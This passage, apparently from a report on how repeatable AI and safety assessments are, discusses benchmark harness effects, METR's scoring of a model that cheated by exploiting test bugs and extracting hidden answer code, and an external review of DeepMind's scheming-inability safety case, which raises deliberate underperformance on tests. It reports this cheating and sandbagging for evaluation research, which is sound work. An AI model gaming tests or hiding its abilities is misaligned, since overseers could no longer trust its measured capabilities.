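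An assessor who tested reasoning effort only with OpenAI's features would conclude that effort hardly matters. Assessors who vary one choice at a time can therefore miss a large effect.

The two headline scores reflect different decisions about whether the developer's memory features are part of the system being measured. Drawing the system boundary for the pedestrian network involved the same kind of decision. ARC Prize treats the standard harness score as a way to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other score as a measure of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

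Neither score is wrong, but it is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. The technology news site TNW explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

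Changing the software doesn't always have such a large effect. In January 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) re-measured 14 models with a larger set of tasks and different testing software. Most of the new results fell within the old confidence intervals, although wide intervals make such agreement more likely.

### How the treatment of cheating changed a score

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes to do the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the team runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

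In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same type of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

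| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

For example, suppose in six runs on a 16-hour task, the model succeeds honestly twice, fails twice and cheats twice. Its success rate is 2 out of 6 (33 per cent) if cheating counts as failure, 2 out of 4 (50 per cent) if the assessor discards the runs with cheating, and 4 out of 6 (67 per cent) if cheating counts as success. Based on this task alone, the model's time horizon would be below 16 hours under the first rule, exactly 16 under the second and above 16 under the third.

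Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

The choice affects how Sol compares with other models. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, 11.3 hours is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust and regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

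Assessors could also disagree about which runs involve cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide how to score them. METR believes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the setup can change how much the scoring rule matters.

Written scoring rules can also be ambiguous. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115 per cent as the maximum score for a level, but its formula squares the ratio after capping it at 1.15, which allows 132 per cent. If one assessor implemented the text and another the formula, they could give the same game different scores when the system beat the human baseline on some levels and fell short on others.

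### What to fix and what to report as a range

The differences in these measurements have three causes, which call for different treatment:

| Cause | Example | Can assessors fix it in advance? | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the model | 2.78% of labels differ between two identical runs | Only partly | The spread over repeated runs |
| Choices in the setup | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra | Yes, for a comparison or a particular product | A range across setups, for claims about the model in general |
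| Choices in the scoring | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | The result by each plausible rule, if the conclusion depends on it |

Assessors can average out randomness by repeating runs, but detecting small improvements takes many repeats. Suppose the scores of two coding models each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. An assessor needs about nine runs of each model (2 × 2.8² × 1.5²/2² ≈ 8.8) to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. This calculation covers only variation between runs on the same tasks, not the sampling variation from choosing different tasks.

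How an assessor should handle the setup depends on the claim. An assessor testing a finished product should use the setup its customers will get, and doesn't need to report a range of scores. But if the claim is that a model can't do something dangerous, a low score in one harness is weak evidence, because somebody else may build a better one. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

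Scoring rules are the easiest to standardize. They also take the least work to vary, since an assessor can apply several rules to the same outputs if those outputs were kept. Yorke's raw outputs are lost, so nobody can recalculate the review scores from a better position in the text. Standardizing a rule doesn't guarantee a meaningful result, though. METR had a standard rule for cheating and still didn't trust the figure it produced.

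### What UK and EU requirements leave open

Yorke also analysed 37 policy documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, to see whether they would lead an organisation to notice such differences. The documents range from the EU's AI Act to non-binding guidance, and both sets call for testing and human oversight of AI systems.

The documents are less specific about repeated runs. A guide for public auditors, which the UK's National Audit Office helped write, recommends running the same prompt several times. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently. But the passages that Yorke cites contain no measure of agreement between runs, and the UK guidance doesn't prescribe a response to each disagreement. An organisation could rerun GPT-4o, find that 2.78 per cent of labels changed, and have no standard to compare this with.

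Organisations can also largely decide what to measure and what counts as good enough. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires metrics and thresholds to be defined in advance, but the provider chooses them. A UK testing framework mentions a threshold of more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs judged acceptable, but only as an example. Yorke found nothing in the relevant passages about the effect of dropping disputed cases, so an organisation could report 79.0 instead of 69.6 per cent without departing from any specific instruction. Broader duties might still rule this out, and Yorke does not claim otherwise.

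Requirements for human review have a similar gap. They cover reviewers' competence and power to intervene, but do not specify how to calculate the score used to select outputs for review.

Some of this freedom seems justified, because an accuracy threshold that suits sorting old parliamentary questions would make little sense for a system that helps to allocate housing. Yorke therefore proposes no common thresholds, but asks organisations to justify their choices and report the setups they tested, the cases they excluded and the individual answers that changed. Yorke didn't test whether such reports would improve anything. Yorke also coded the documents with AI assistance and gives no agreement rate between coders, so a second reader might have found somewhat different gaps.

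The UK documents mostly expect a public body to check its own use of AI, while the EU's AI Act places many of the testing duties on the provider. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The UK's template for public transparency records allows a public body to leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models, in which case an outside assessor could not tell from the record which model to test.

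## Six reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case

Even a carefully measured test score needs an argument to show that a model is safe enough to use, and a second assessor may accept the score but reject the argument. In 2025 Google DeepMind published such an argument for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six outsiders reviewed it, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes how they worked and what they found.

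### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the car with the pedestrian network, the top claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians reliably enough for city driving by day. Two smaller claims could be that the network detects pedestrians, supported by test results, and that the braking program reacts in time, supported by timing measurements. The argument is the reason to think that the smaller claims together establish the larger one. A reviewer could accept the evidence for both smaller claims and still reject this argument, because it includes no claim about the brakes themselves.

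DeepMind's safety case is about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities needed to cause severe harm, even if it has such goals.

The argument has two branches. According to the first, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them. DeepMind bases the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as they are. According to the second branch, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two abilities, because it did badly on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. With H for "the model could cause severe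 harm", S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument is:

1. If H, then S and A.
2. Not S, or not A.
3. Therefore, not H.

The third line follows from the first two, and a computer could check that step. The reviewers therefore had to judge whether the first two lines are true, which depends on what "severe harm", "stealth" and "situational awareness" mean.

### How the review worked

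The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, but some had never worked on a safety case.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) explain in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that using it means checking whether the argument is sound (the positive side), which defeaters threaten it (the negative side), and whether somebody has accepted the doubts that remain. Bloomfield also co-authored the review, so the team was well placed to apply the framework as intended, and a team without one of its inventors might apply it differently.

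After background reading, all six read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then checked the scope and structure of the argument, modelled the system, and worked out how a model inside the company could cause severe harm. Smaller groups examined the evidence and the literature that DeepMind cited.

Two reviewers did the main search for defeaters, covering every element of the argument. Each took one branch and then criticised the other's work, so only one person searched each branch from scratch. The published list has about 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already noted. This overlap isn't comparable to the one between the defence companies' independent lists, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's defeaters before making their own list. It does show that a second party could add about as many defeaters as it started with.

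Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the safety case. In one, the team argues that the tests can't establish that the model lacks the two abilities, partly because a model might deliberately do badly on them. In another, it argues that DeepMind has not shown human oversight to be as effective as the safety case assumes. In the third, it argues that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that builds and changes it. All three are meant to show that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, not that severe harm will happen.

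Barrett and colleagues conclude that the safety case has important gaps by the standard of a high-stakes deployment decision. They add that these gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to DeepMind.

### What the reviewers found separately

The separate first readings could have been a good test of repeatability across assessors, because six people read the same document with the same preparation. However, Barrett and colleagues pool the results, without listing each reviewer's findings or giving a figure for how much they overlapped.

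The participants could already tell at this early stage that the safety case was incomplete, so they seem to have agreed on the overall verdict. They agreed less on the reasons. Many of the later findings were present in the first notes, but only when the team combined everyone's notes. Reviewers' experience with AI, AI testing and safety assurance clearly affected how many concerns they spotted immediately. A company that hired only one of the six could therefore have received the same verdict with a considerably shorter list of problems to fix.

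At the end, the team returned to its notes from the first, free readings and found several significant doubts that nobody had developed during the structured work. One was that the safety case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when the ability may be partial. Another was that the argument seems to be partly about the model's inability to scheme and partly about human control over the model. A team that had gone straight to the structured checks might have missed these points.

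Two parts of the review also weigh the same evidence differently. In the appendix on evidence, the results of two of the five stealth tests count as weak evidence, because several other explanations fit them about as well as a lack of stealth does. In the first counter-case, the same two results count as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. The difference is small, and Barrett and colleagues don't comment on it. But the team wrote the two parts in different workstreams, and they are the nearest thing in the review to two assessments of one item.

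### Choices that another team could make differently

DeepMind's document left several things undefined, and the reviewers had to fill them in before they could continue. The table compares what they chose with alternatives that another competent team could defend:

| Missing from the safety case | What the reviewers used | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support for a decision to deploy | Research into methods |
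| Severe harm | One incident with losses above $1 billion, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties | Over 50 people dead or badly injured, as in a New York law that the reviewers consulted |
| System | 11 components, including tools, memory, monitors and people | The language model and the people who oversee it |
| Place of use | Possibly all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Google DeepMind only |
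| Criticality | High | Lower, if oversight works well |

The document's purpose matters most, because it determines how much evidence a reviewer should demand. Each reviewer separately considered why DeepMind might have published it, and their combined list has 14 possible purposes, including supporting a decision to deploy the model, shaping industry standards and heading off regulation. DeepMind's own documents left the purpose unclear. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a published summary of the model and its testing, cites the safety case, which suggests that it played a part in the deployment decision. But the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers chose the stricter standard. A team that read the document as research would not have expected a log of hazards or a numerical risk target, and so would have reported several fewer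 gaps.

Whether a counterexample counts depends on how severe harm is defined. DeepMind claims that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike crash meets the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Another DeepMind paper describes severe harm as requiring an incident to significantly harm humanity, and perhaps neither accident did.

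The claim as DeepMind worded it has no exception for mistakes, so both examples count against it, even though a defender could fairly object that they were honest mistakes and the safety case is about covert action. The top claim is also worded broadly. It rules out severe harm of any kind, while the text around it mostly discusses harm through scheming.

Drawing the system raised the same difficulty as drawing the control structures in STPA. In DeepMind's argument, the system is largely a language model with human overseers around it. The reviewers' drawing has 11 components, and DeepMind's tests cover only one of them, the language model. Much of the reviewers' criticism follows from this drawing, because it makes the tests look narrow. The drawing seems closer to how companies use such models, but the reviewers had to infer it from public information and could not know which tools or permissions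 Gemini 2.5 Pro has inside Google.

The reviewers rated criticality, or how much could go wrong, by the severity of the harm, how exposed people are to it, and how well somebody could control it once it started. They rated severity at the highest level and exposure as substantial even if only DeepMind used the model. They considered controllability uncertain, largely because they doubted the human oversight. This makes the rating partly circular, because a team that believed DeepMind's claim about oversight would rate controllability higher and criticality lower. It would then ask for less evidence and be more likely to accept the safety case, including that claim.

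The reviewers followed guidance that discourages arguments in which either of two claims is enough, such as "not S, or not A", because in many cases only both together give adequate confidence. They therefore recommended that DeepMind argue for both. An "or" argument is logically valid, and a team with other guidance might not have objected to it. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This is a sensible way to counter the authors' bias towards their own conclusion, but a team that started out neutral might have written a milder report.

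### Likelihoods that the reviewers did not publish

Assurance 2.0 includes confirmation measures, which express how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. A common one is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence makes no difference. Suppose the claim is that a model lacks stealth, and the evidence is that it failed a stealth test. Two reviewers agree that a model without stealth would fail with a probability of 0.9. One thinks a stealthy model would still fail with a probability of 0.3, perhaps because the test also requires good planning, and the other says 0.6. Their ratios are therefore 3 and 1.5. If both initially gave the claim a 50 per cent probability, the first is now 75 per cent confident in it and the second 60 per cent, and neither has data to show that the other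 is wrong.

Counting the independent tests causes a larger problem. The reviewers found that nine of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model has to notice that it must change a configuration file. They considered the suite equivalent to about three different tests. Ratios from independent tests multiply, so if each test has a ratio of 2, three tests give a combined ratio of 8, while 11 would give 2¹¹, or 2,048.

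Barrett and colleagues therefore use five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of publishing numerical likelihoods. They explain that assigning likelihoods is highly subjective, that the pieces of evidence overlap, and that the main disputes are about whether the tests measure the right thing. They find moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities the tests measure, but only weak confirmation that it lacks those that would matter in real use.

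This was probably the right decision, because precise numbers would have suggested more agreement than anyone had shown. But words can also hide disagreement, since the reviewers with ratios of 3 and 1.5 might both write "weak confirmation" and never discover that they differ. The two team members who weighed the evidence found that the exercise helped their own understanding, but they did not find its outputs useful. Barrett and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed before they settled on a category.

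Diemert and colleagues describe stronger evidence against numerical confidence. Many researchers have proposed formulas that combine an assessor's confidence in each part of an argument into one figure for the top claim. When Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples from several of these proposals, they mostly failed or got implausible results. They were using published inputs, so the failures came from the methods and their descriptions rather than from assessors' judgements.

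### Developers and outsiders reading the same text

DeepMind takes a more favourable view of its safety case. It considers current models almost certainly incapable of severe harm through scheming, and expects the argument to hold for immediate successors within about four months. It calls its own defeaters important but evidently doesn't think they overturn the conclusion. It holds that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. As Barrett and colleagues understand it, DeepMind deliberately made the top claim broad because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming.

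The two sides had little contact. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but Barrett and colleagues report no comments from it. They did not see DeepMind's internal documents, so they could establish that the published paper contains no hazard log or criticality rating, but not whether DeepMind has them. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from seeing different evidence rather than judging the same evidence differently.

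METR had better access when it reviewed reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The first of these reports, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, concludes that the risk of the models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage is very low but not negligible. METR saw drafts with and without the redactions made for the public, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* announced the release of METR's review together with one by an internal team at Anthropic. Readers can compare the internal and external reviews of the same report, which they can't do for DeepMind's safety case.

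METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March 2026 versions of the report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published both reviews with an appendix on how they differ, and expected the public report to come to resemble the March version (METR, 2026). This is useful for repeatability because a reader can tell whether a judgement changed along with the text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the adequacy of the information the same way for both versions, finding that they generally presented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. Because METR wrote both reviews, they don't show whether another organisation would have agreed.

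In another case, METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's reasoning in a February 2026 risk report, in the section on AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) makes two objections. First, METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers (ones that are right as often as the respondents' confidence implies) from surveys like the one Anthropic used. Second, the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much to rely on the survey answers and which dangers the argument had to cover, not about what the respondents had said, so a more exact transcript of the survey would not have reduced their disagreement.

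### How practitioners gain confidence

The lack of any comparison between reviewers is not unique to AI. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems such as cars, aircraft and nuclear plants. Assurance cases are the wider class of argument that includes safety cases. The interviewees averaged 16 years of experience in assurance. All 19 had relied on some form of review to gain confidence in a case. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Five described a stricter kind of review in which the reviewer checks at each step of the argument whether the smaller claims support the larger one.

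They generally preferred such qualitative methods to numerical ones, but some had doubts about them. One thought the profession puts too much trust in peer review. The obstacles participants mentioned included extra work, poor guidance, and the subjectivity of the results.

Defeaters helped some participants. One participant's organisation had already produced several safety cases for its product when it first searched for defeaters systematically. It found about 25 problems it had not noticed before and could not easily fix about half of them. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that earlier reviewers of the same argument had all missed the same problems.

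The participants also explained why two searches for defeaters can end differently. There is no rule for when to stop, and a defeater can often be reworded as an ordinary claim, or the reverse, so the count depends on style. This undermines one proposed measure of confidence, the number of defeaters resolved out of all those identified. Suppose one assessor stops after finding 12 defeaters and the authors resolve them all, while a more persistent assessor finds 25 and the authors resolve 20. The first case scores 12 out of 12 and the second 20 out of 25, although the second has survived more scrutiny.

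Assessors also disagree about how resolving a defeater should affect confidence in an argument. On one view, it only restores the confidence they had before anyone raised the doubt. On another, the argument deserves more confidence than before because it survived the challenge. Two reviewers could therefore accept the same answers to the same defeaters and still have different levels of confidence.

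Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) found similar variation in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. Some organisations search for defeaters once, while others return repeatedly to the riskiest parts of a case. Some look for risks in general, and others try to break the argument. Gohar and colleagues warn that without a systematic process, the outcome can depend on the reviewers' expertise. Barrett and colleagues noticed the same thing in their own team.

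The interviews do not measure how often reviewers agree, because no two participants judged the same case for the study. The researchers also recruited participants through their own contacts, and 13 of the 19 worked in North America. The study directly tested agreement only between the two analysts who labelled the interview transcripts. For each passage, the researchers divided the number of labels both analysts chose by the number of different labels either chose. The average was 71 per cent for broad categories and 57 per cent for detailed labels before the analysts discussed their choices, and 98 and 97 per cent afterwards. Only the earlier figures measure agreement between people working independently, and labelling transcripts is arguably easier than judging a safety argument.

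### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review an argument many times at little cost, so the repeatability of its reviews should be easier to test. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash the text of four assurance cases, including one for a pump that delivers pain relief and one for part of Baidu's Apollo driving system. Newer models have since surpassed all four.

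Each model judged each case by four criteria from a widely used standard for assurance cases: whether the reviewer can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether its wording is complete and unambiguous, and whether it withstands criticism. The models had to list problems, suggest improvements and give a rating from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Yu and colleagues tried three sets of instructions and ran everything five times, which produced 960 reviews.

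The models' average ratings were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, which Yu and colleagues take as a consensus that the cases were of moderate quality. But models with similar averages can still disagree about individual cases, just as the two assessors disagreed despite giving vLLM equal totals.

Yu and colleagues measured the models' agreement on ratings with Fleiss' kappa, which was negative in nine of the 12 combinations of criterion and instructions and never higher than 0.15. The models therefore agreed about as often as they would by chance. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, as it was for the mostly accepted controls, so without the raw figures we can't tell how often the models differed or by how much. But kappa values this low do mean that the ratings didn't reliably indicate which cases were better.

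Yu and colleagues measured consistency between models, but they report the repeated runs only as averages over all five. The averages don't show whether a model gave the same case a 2 on one run and a 4 on the next, which an engineer using a single review would need to know.

One co-author rated all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, again from 1 (best) to 5. Correctness was not measured because no reference reviews were publicly available for comparison. A second co-author helped write the rating guidelines after both had rated a sample separately, but Yu and colleagues do not report how well the two agreed. DeepSeek-R1 with step-by-step instructions and an example review had the best average across the three qualities, 1.95, and GPT-4o with neither had the worst, 3.59. The better instructions seem to have helped all four models, although the size of the improvement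 depends on one person's judgement.

Some defects in the cases were unambiguous, which allowed a limited check of the reviews' correctness. The pump's safety case uses the same label for different claims, which the standard forbids. The models consistently found at least half of these duplicates, but not all. In one review, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that two claims with the same label both lacked evidence, when only one did. All four models also missed some claims that the authors had left without support. Researchers could plant such defects and count how many each human or machine reviewer finds, to measure correctness separately from agreement.

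The models had the most trouble judging whether the wording was complete and unambiguous. They often flagged documents mentioned in a case as missing, when the documents existed but nobody had given them to the models. DeepMind's reviewers also lacked documents mentioned in the case, but said they could not tell whether those documents existed.

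## How to make non-formal assessment more repeatable

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to decide for themselves what the system was and what counted as severe harm. Other assessors had to interpret vague scoring words or choose their own thresholds. These problems have fairly obvious remedies, but it is hard to know how well the remedies work. A good test would be to randomly divide assessors into two groups, give both the same system to assess, use the remedy in only one group, and compare how often assessors agree within each group. Such experiments seem to be very rare, so most of the evidence is indirect.

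| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost | Evidence that it makes assessors agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen description of the system and its conditions of use | Assessing different versions or boundaries | Rewriting it after every change | Before-and-after comparison for an ammonia store |
| Written procedure | Skipping or replacing steps | Paperwork | Narrower spread in chemical risk analysis |
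| Scales anchored by examples | Reading the same word differently | Choosing and updating the examples | No controlled comparison known |
| List of admissible evidence | Counting different documents | Loss of good evidence in an unexpected form | No controlled comparison known |
| Analysis choices fixed before anyone sees results | Picking thresholds or exclusions to suit the data | A plan that may not fit surprises | Same data and same rule give the same verdict |
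| Training on shared examples | Different scoring habits | Time, and copying the trainer's mistakes | High agreement after training, but no untrained group |
| Independent double assessment with recorded adjudication | One person's slip deciding the result | At least twice the work | One small study, which measured accuracy |
| Automation of steps that need no judgement | Slips in mechanical work | Checking the tool | Identical results when rerun |
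| Formal proof of precisely stated properties | Disagreement about whether a model has them | Specialists' time | Anyone can rerun the proof |

### The system description and the written procedure

A frozen description identifies the exact version of the system and lists the conditions in which people will use it. For the pedestrian network, it would include a digital fingerprint of the weights, the camera model, the code that shrinks the picture, and whether people will use the system at dusk or in rain. Yu and colleagues point out that a safety case writer may assume that reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do. Reviewers then have to search for the argument and evidence, and two reviewers may find different things.

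When the ASSURANCE teams used the same values for a few inputs, most of their accident frequencies moved closer together. But the assessors of KServe and vLLM worked from frozen versions and still disagreed on many scores, so a frozen description isn't enough by itself to make an assessment repeatable.

A written procedure also specifies what assessors do with the description. A popular one for machine learning is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages with 17 activities, and uses "shall" for everything compulsory. For instance, the team shall explicitly define the system's environment, to ensure consistency when it derives the safety requirements. The journal version, *Safety Assurance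 of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), has 18 activities and 36 lettered inputs and outputs. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for part of the safety case.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the process with a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car:

| Stage | What the team must produce | What remains a judgement in the example |
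|---|---|---|
| Scope | Descriptions of the system and its environment, and safety requirements for the network | Whether detecting a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres is safe enough |
| Requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements | Whether a "mean average precision" of 0.90 captures the safety requirements |
| Data | Requirements for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and three separate datasets | Whether pictures from a different camera are comparable |
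| Learning | A log of development decisions and internal test results | How to trade missed signs against false alarms |
| Verification | Results on data that the developers have not used, and a justification of those data | Whether the pictures are difficult enough |
| Deployment | A log of assumptions, a hardware check and integration tests | Whether the compressed network in the car is still good enough |

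The second row shows how much can depend on a judgement. Average precision combines the share of real signs that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are real. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 92 per cent of frames, places its boxes accurately and never gives a false alarm. Its average precision is 0.92, so it meets the 0.90 requirement but fails the safety requirement of 95 per cent. Paterson and colleagues require the team to show that the threshold satisfies the safety requirements, but one assessor might notice that it doesn't and another might accept a plausible argument that it does.

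The data requirements also leave room for disagreement. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent each "viable" one. Two teams could disagree about whether heavy fog with strong glare is viable, and so collect different pictures.

Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, describe another difficulty that other researchers met when applying AMLAS. The argument splits a claim of sufficient safety into smaller claims that the data are sufficient and the network is correct enough, but these depend on each other. An assessor can't decide how good the data must be without knowing how well the network copes with gaps in them. Two assessors who divide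 the argument between them could therefore each make assumptions that the other would reject.

Like York, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, leaves words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" open in its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* so that the objectives fit many industries. It expects users to describe and justify how they have interpreted these words. A second assessor may still disagree, but a written justification makes the disagreement much easier to find.

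No one yet knows whether AMLAS makes assessors agree more often. Paterson and colleagues list applications to an automatic brake, a wildfire alarm and a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients. Because these are different systems, their safety cases can't show whether two teams assessing the same system would reach the same result. A direct test would give two teams the stop sign detector and record the first of the 18 activities at which their decisions differ.

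### Replacing judgement with fixed tests

Security evaluators have gone further and removed some of the judgement. For *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 experts about DO-178C and Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and firewalls. Private laboratories carry out Common Criteria evaluations and vendors choose the laboratory, so a vendor can pick a lenient one if laboratories judge differently.

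Interviewees reported visible differences between American and European practice. One policymaker said evaluators moved away from reviewing source code because it was risky for vendors and expensive for laboratories, and because there was "no sense of consistency". Documents called Protection Profiles now prescribe exact test activities for each type of product. The change was also meant to cut certification from years to months.

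Fixed tests probably made the results more repeatable, although Ferreira and colleagues give no agreement figures. They also made laboratories less likely to find flaws visible only in the code. Aviation evaluators kept access to code and relied on yearly international meetings, position papers on particular technologies and continuous training. One interviewee perceived evaluators from different countries "as doing the same things", which is encouraging but only an impression.

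### Scales, evidence lists and training

An anchored scale gives assessors a real case to compare with, instead of only a word such as "partial". The KServe assessors' rubric could have included one repository for each score, preferably close to a boundary, with the reason it got, say, a 1 and not a 2. It could also have required different evidence for each score. For vulnerability scanning, a policy document might earn at most a 1, and a 2 might require the file that schedules the scans. However, a project with a working scanner on a private server would then score too low.

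Assessors who share only a rubric still often disagree. For *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a collection of safety tests for AI agents, three reviewers scored 155 test cases from 0 to 10 on six qualities and recommended accepting, revising or excluding each case. All three made the same recommendation for 93 cases (60 per cent), and two of the three agreed on each of the others. On average, a randomly chosen pair of reviewers would agree on 73 per cent of the cases. Since nobody reviewed the cases without the rubric, we can't tell how much it helped.

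The evidence for training has the same gap. The participants who rated flaws in a payment protocol agreed closely with the original rater after practising on two examples, but the study had no untrained group, so they might have done nearly as well with the rubric alone. Trainees can also learn the trainer's mistakes, which raises agreement without improving accuracy.

### Fixing choices before seeing the results

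The two assessors who reached opposite verdicts on the same pedestrian pictures would have agreed if they had decided together beforehand whether to compare the threshold with the measured miss rate or with the upper end of its confidence interval. Two assessors who each fix a different rule in advance will still disagree.

A shared plan also stops assessors from raising agreement by deleting whatever they disagree about. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), researchers interviewed nine practitioners, labelled the transcripts, calculated Cohen's kappa and removed the labels that did not reach "substantial" agreement. This is reasonable in an exploratory study but would be dangerous in a safety assessment. If two assessors agree on 36 of 40 clear controls and 5 of 10 unclear ones, deleting the unclear ones raises their agreement from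 82 to 90 per cent but removes the controls that most need attention.

Assessors can't plan for everything. An assessor who has never seen a model cheat, for example, might have no rule for cheating. Assessors can depart from the plan in such cases, provided they also report the result the original plan would have given.

### Working alone and then in a group

*A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems* (Beckers, Holling and colleagues, 2016) tested whether discussion improves a hazard analysis. Eight master's students, each with at least a year's experience in the car industry, analysed an electronic lock that blocks the steering of a parked car. They received a description of the lock, a step-by-step method, four guide words and six driving situations. After working alone for 90 minutes, they formed two groups of four and had 20 minutes to agree on the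 most severe hazard, its causes and its risk ratings.

Beckers and colleagues measured precision, the share of form fields that participants filled in correctly. They counted an answer as correct if it matched their own earlier analysis or if a senior safety engineer accepted it. For the hazard fields, precision rose from 84.3 per cent for individuals to 93.7 per cent for groups, which they call a significant increase. For the risk ratings, it rose from 84.3 to 87.5 per cent, which was not significant.

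These gains seem to have come mainly from discussion correcting the weakest analyses. Working alone, seven participants filled in six to eight of the eight hazard fields correctly, and one filled in only two. Without that person, the individual average would have been 92.9 per cent, almost the same as the groups'. For the risk ratings, five of the eight participants scored 100 per cent alone, so the groups did worse than the typical individual. Correcting the weakest analyses still helps repeatability, because the result depends less on who does the work.

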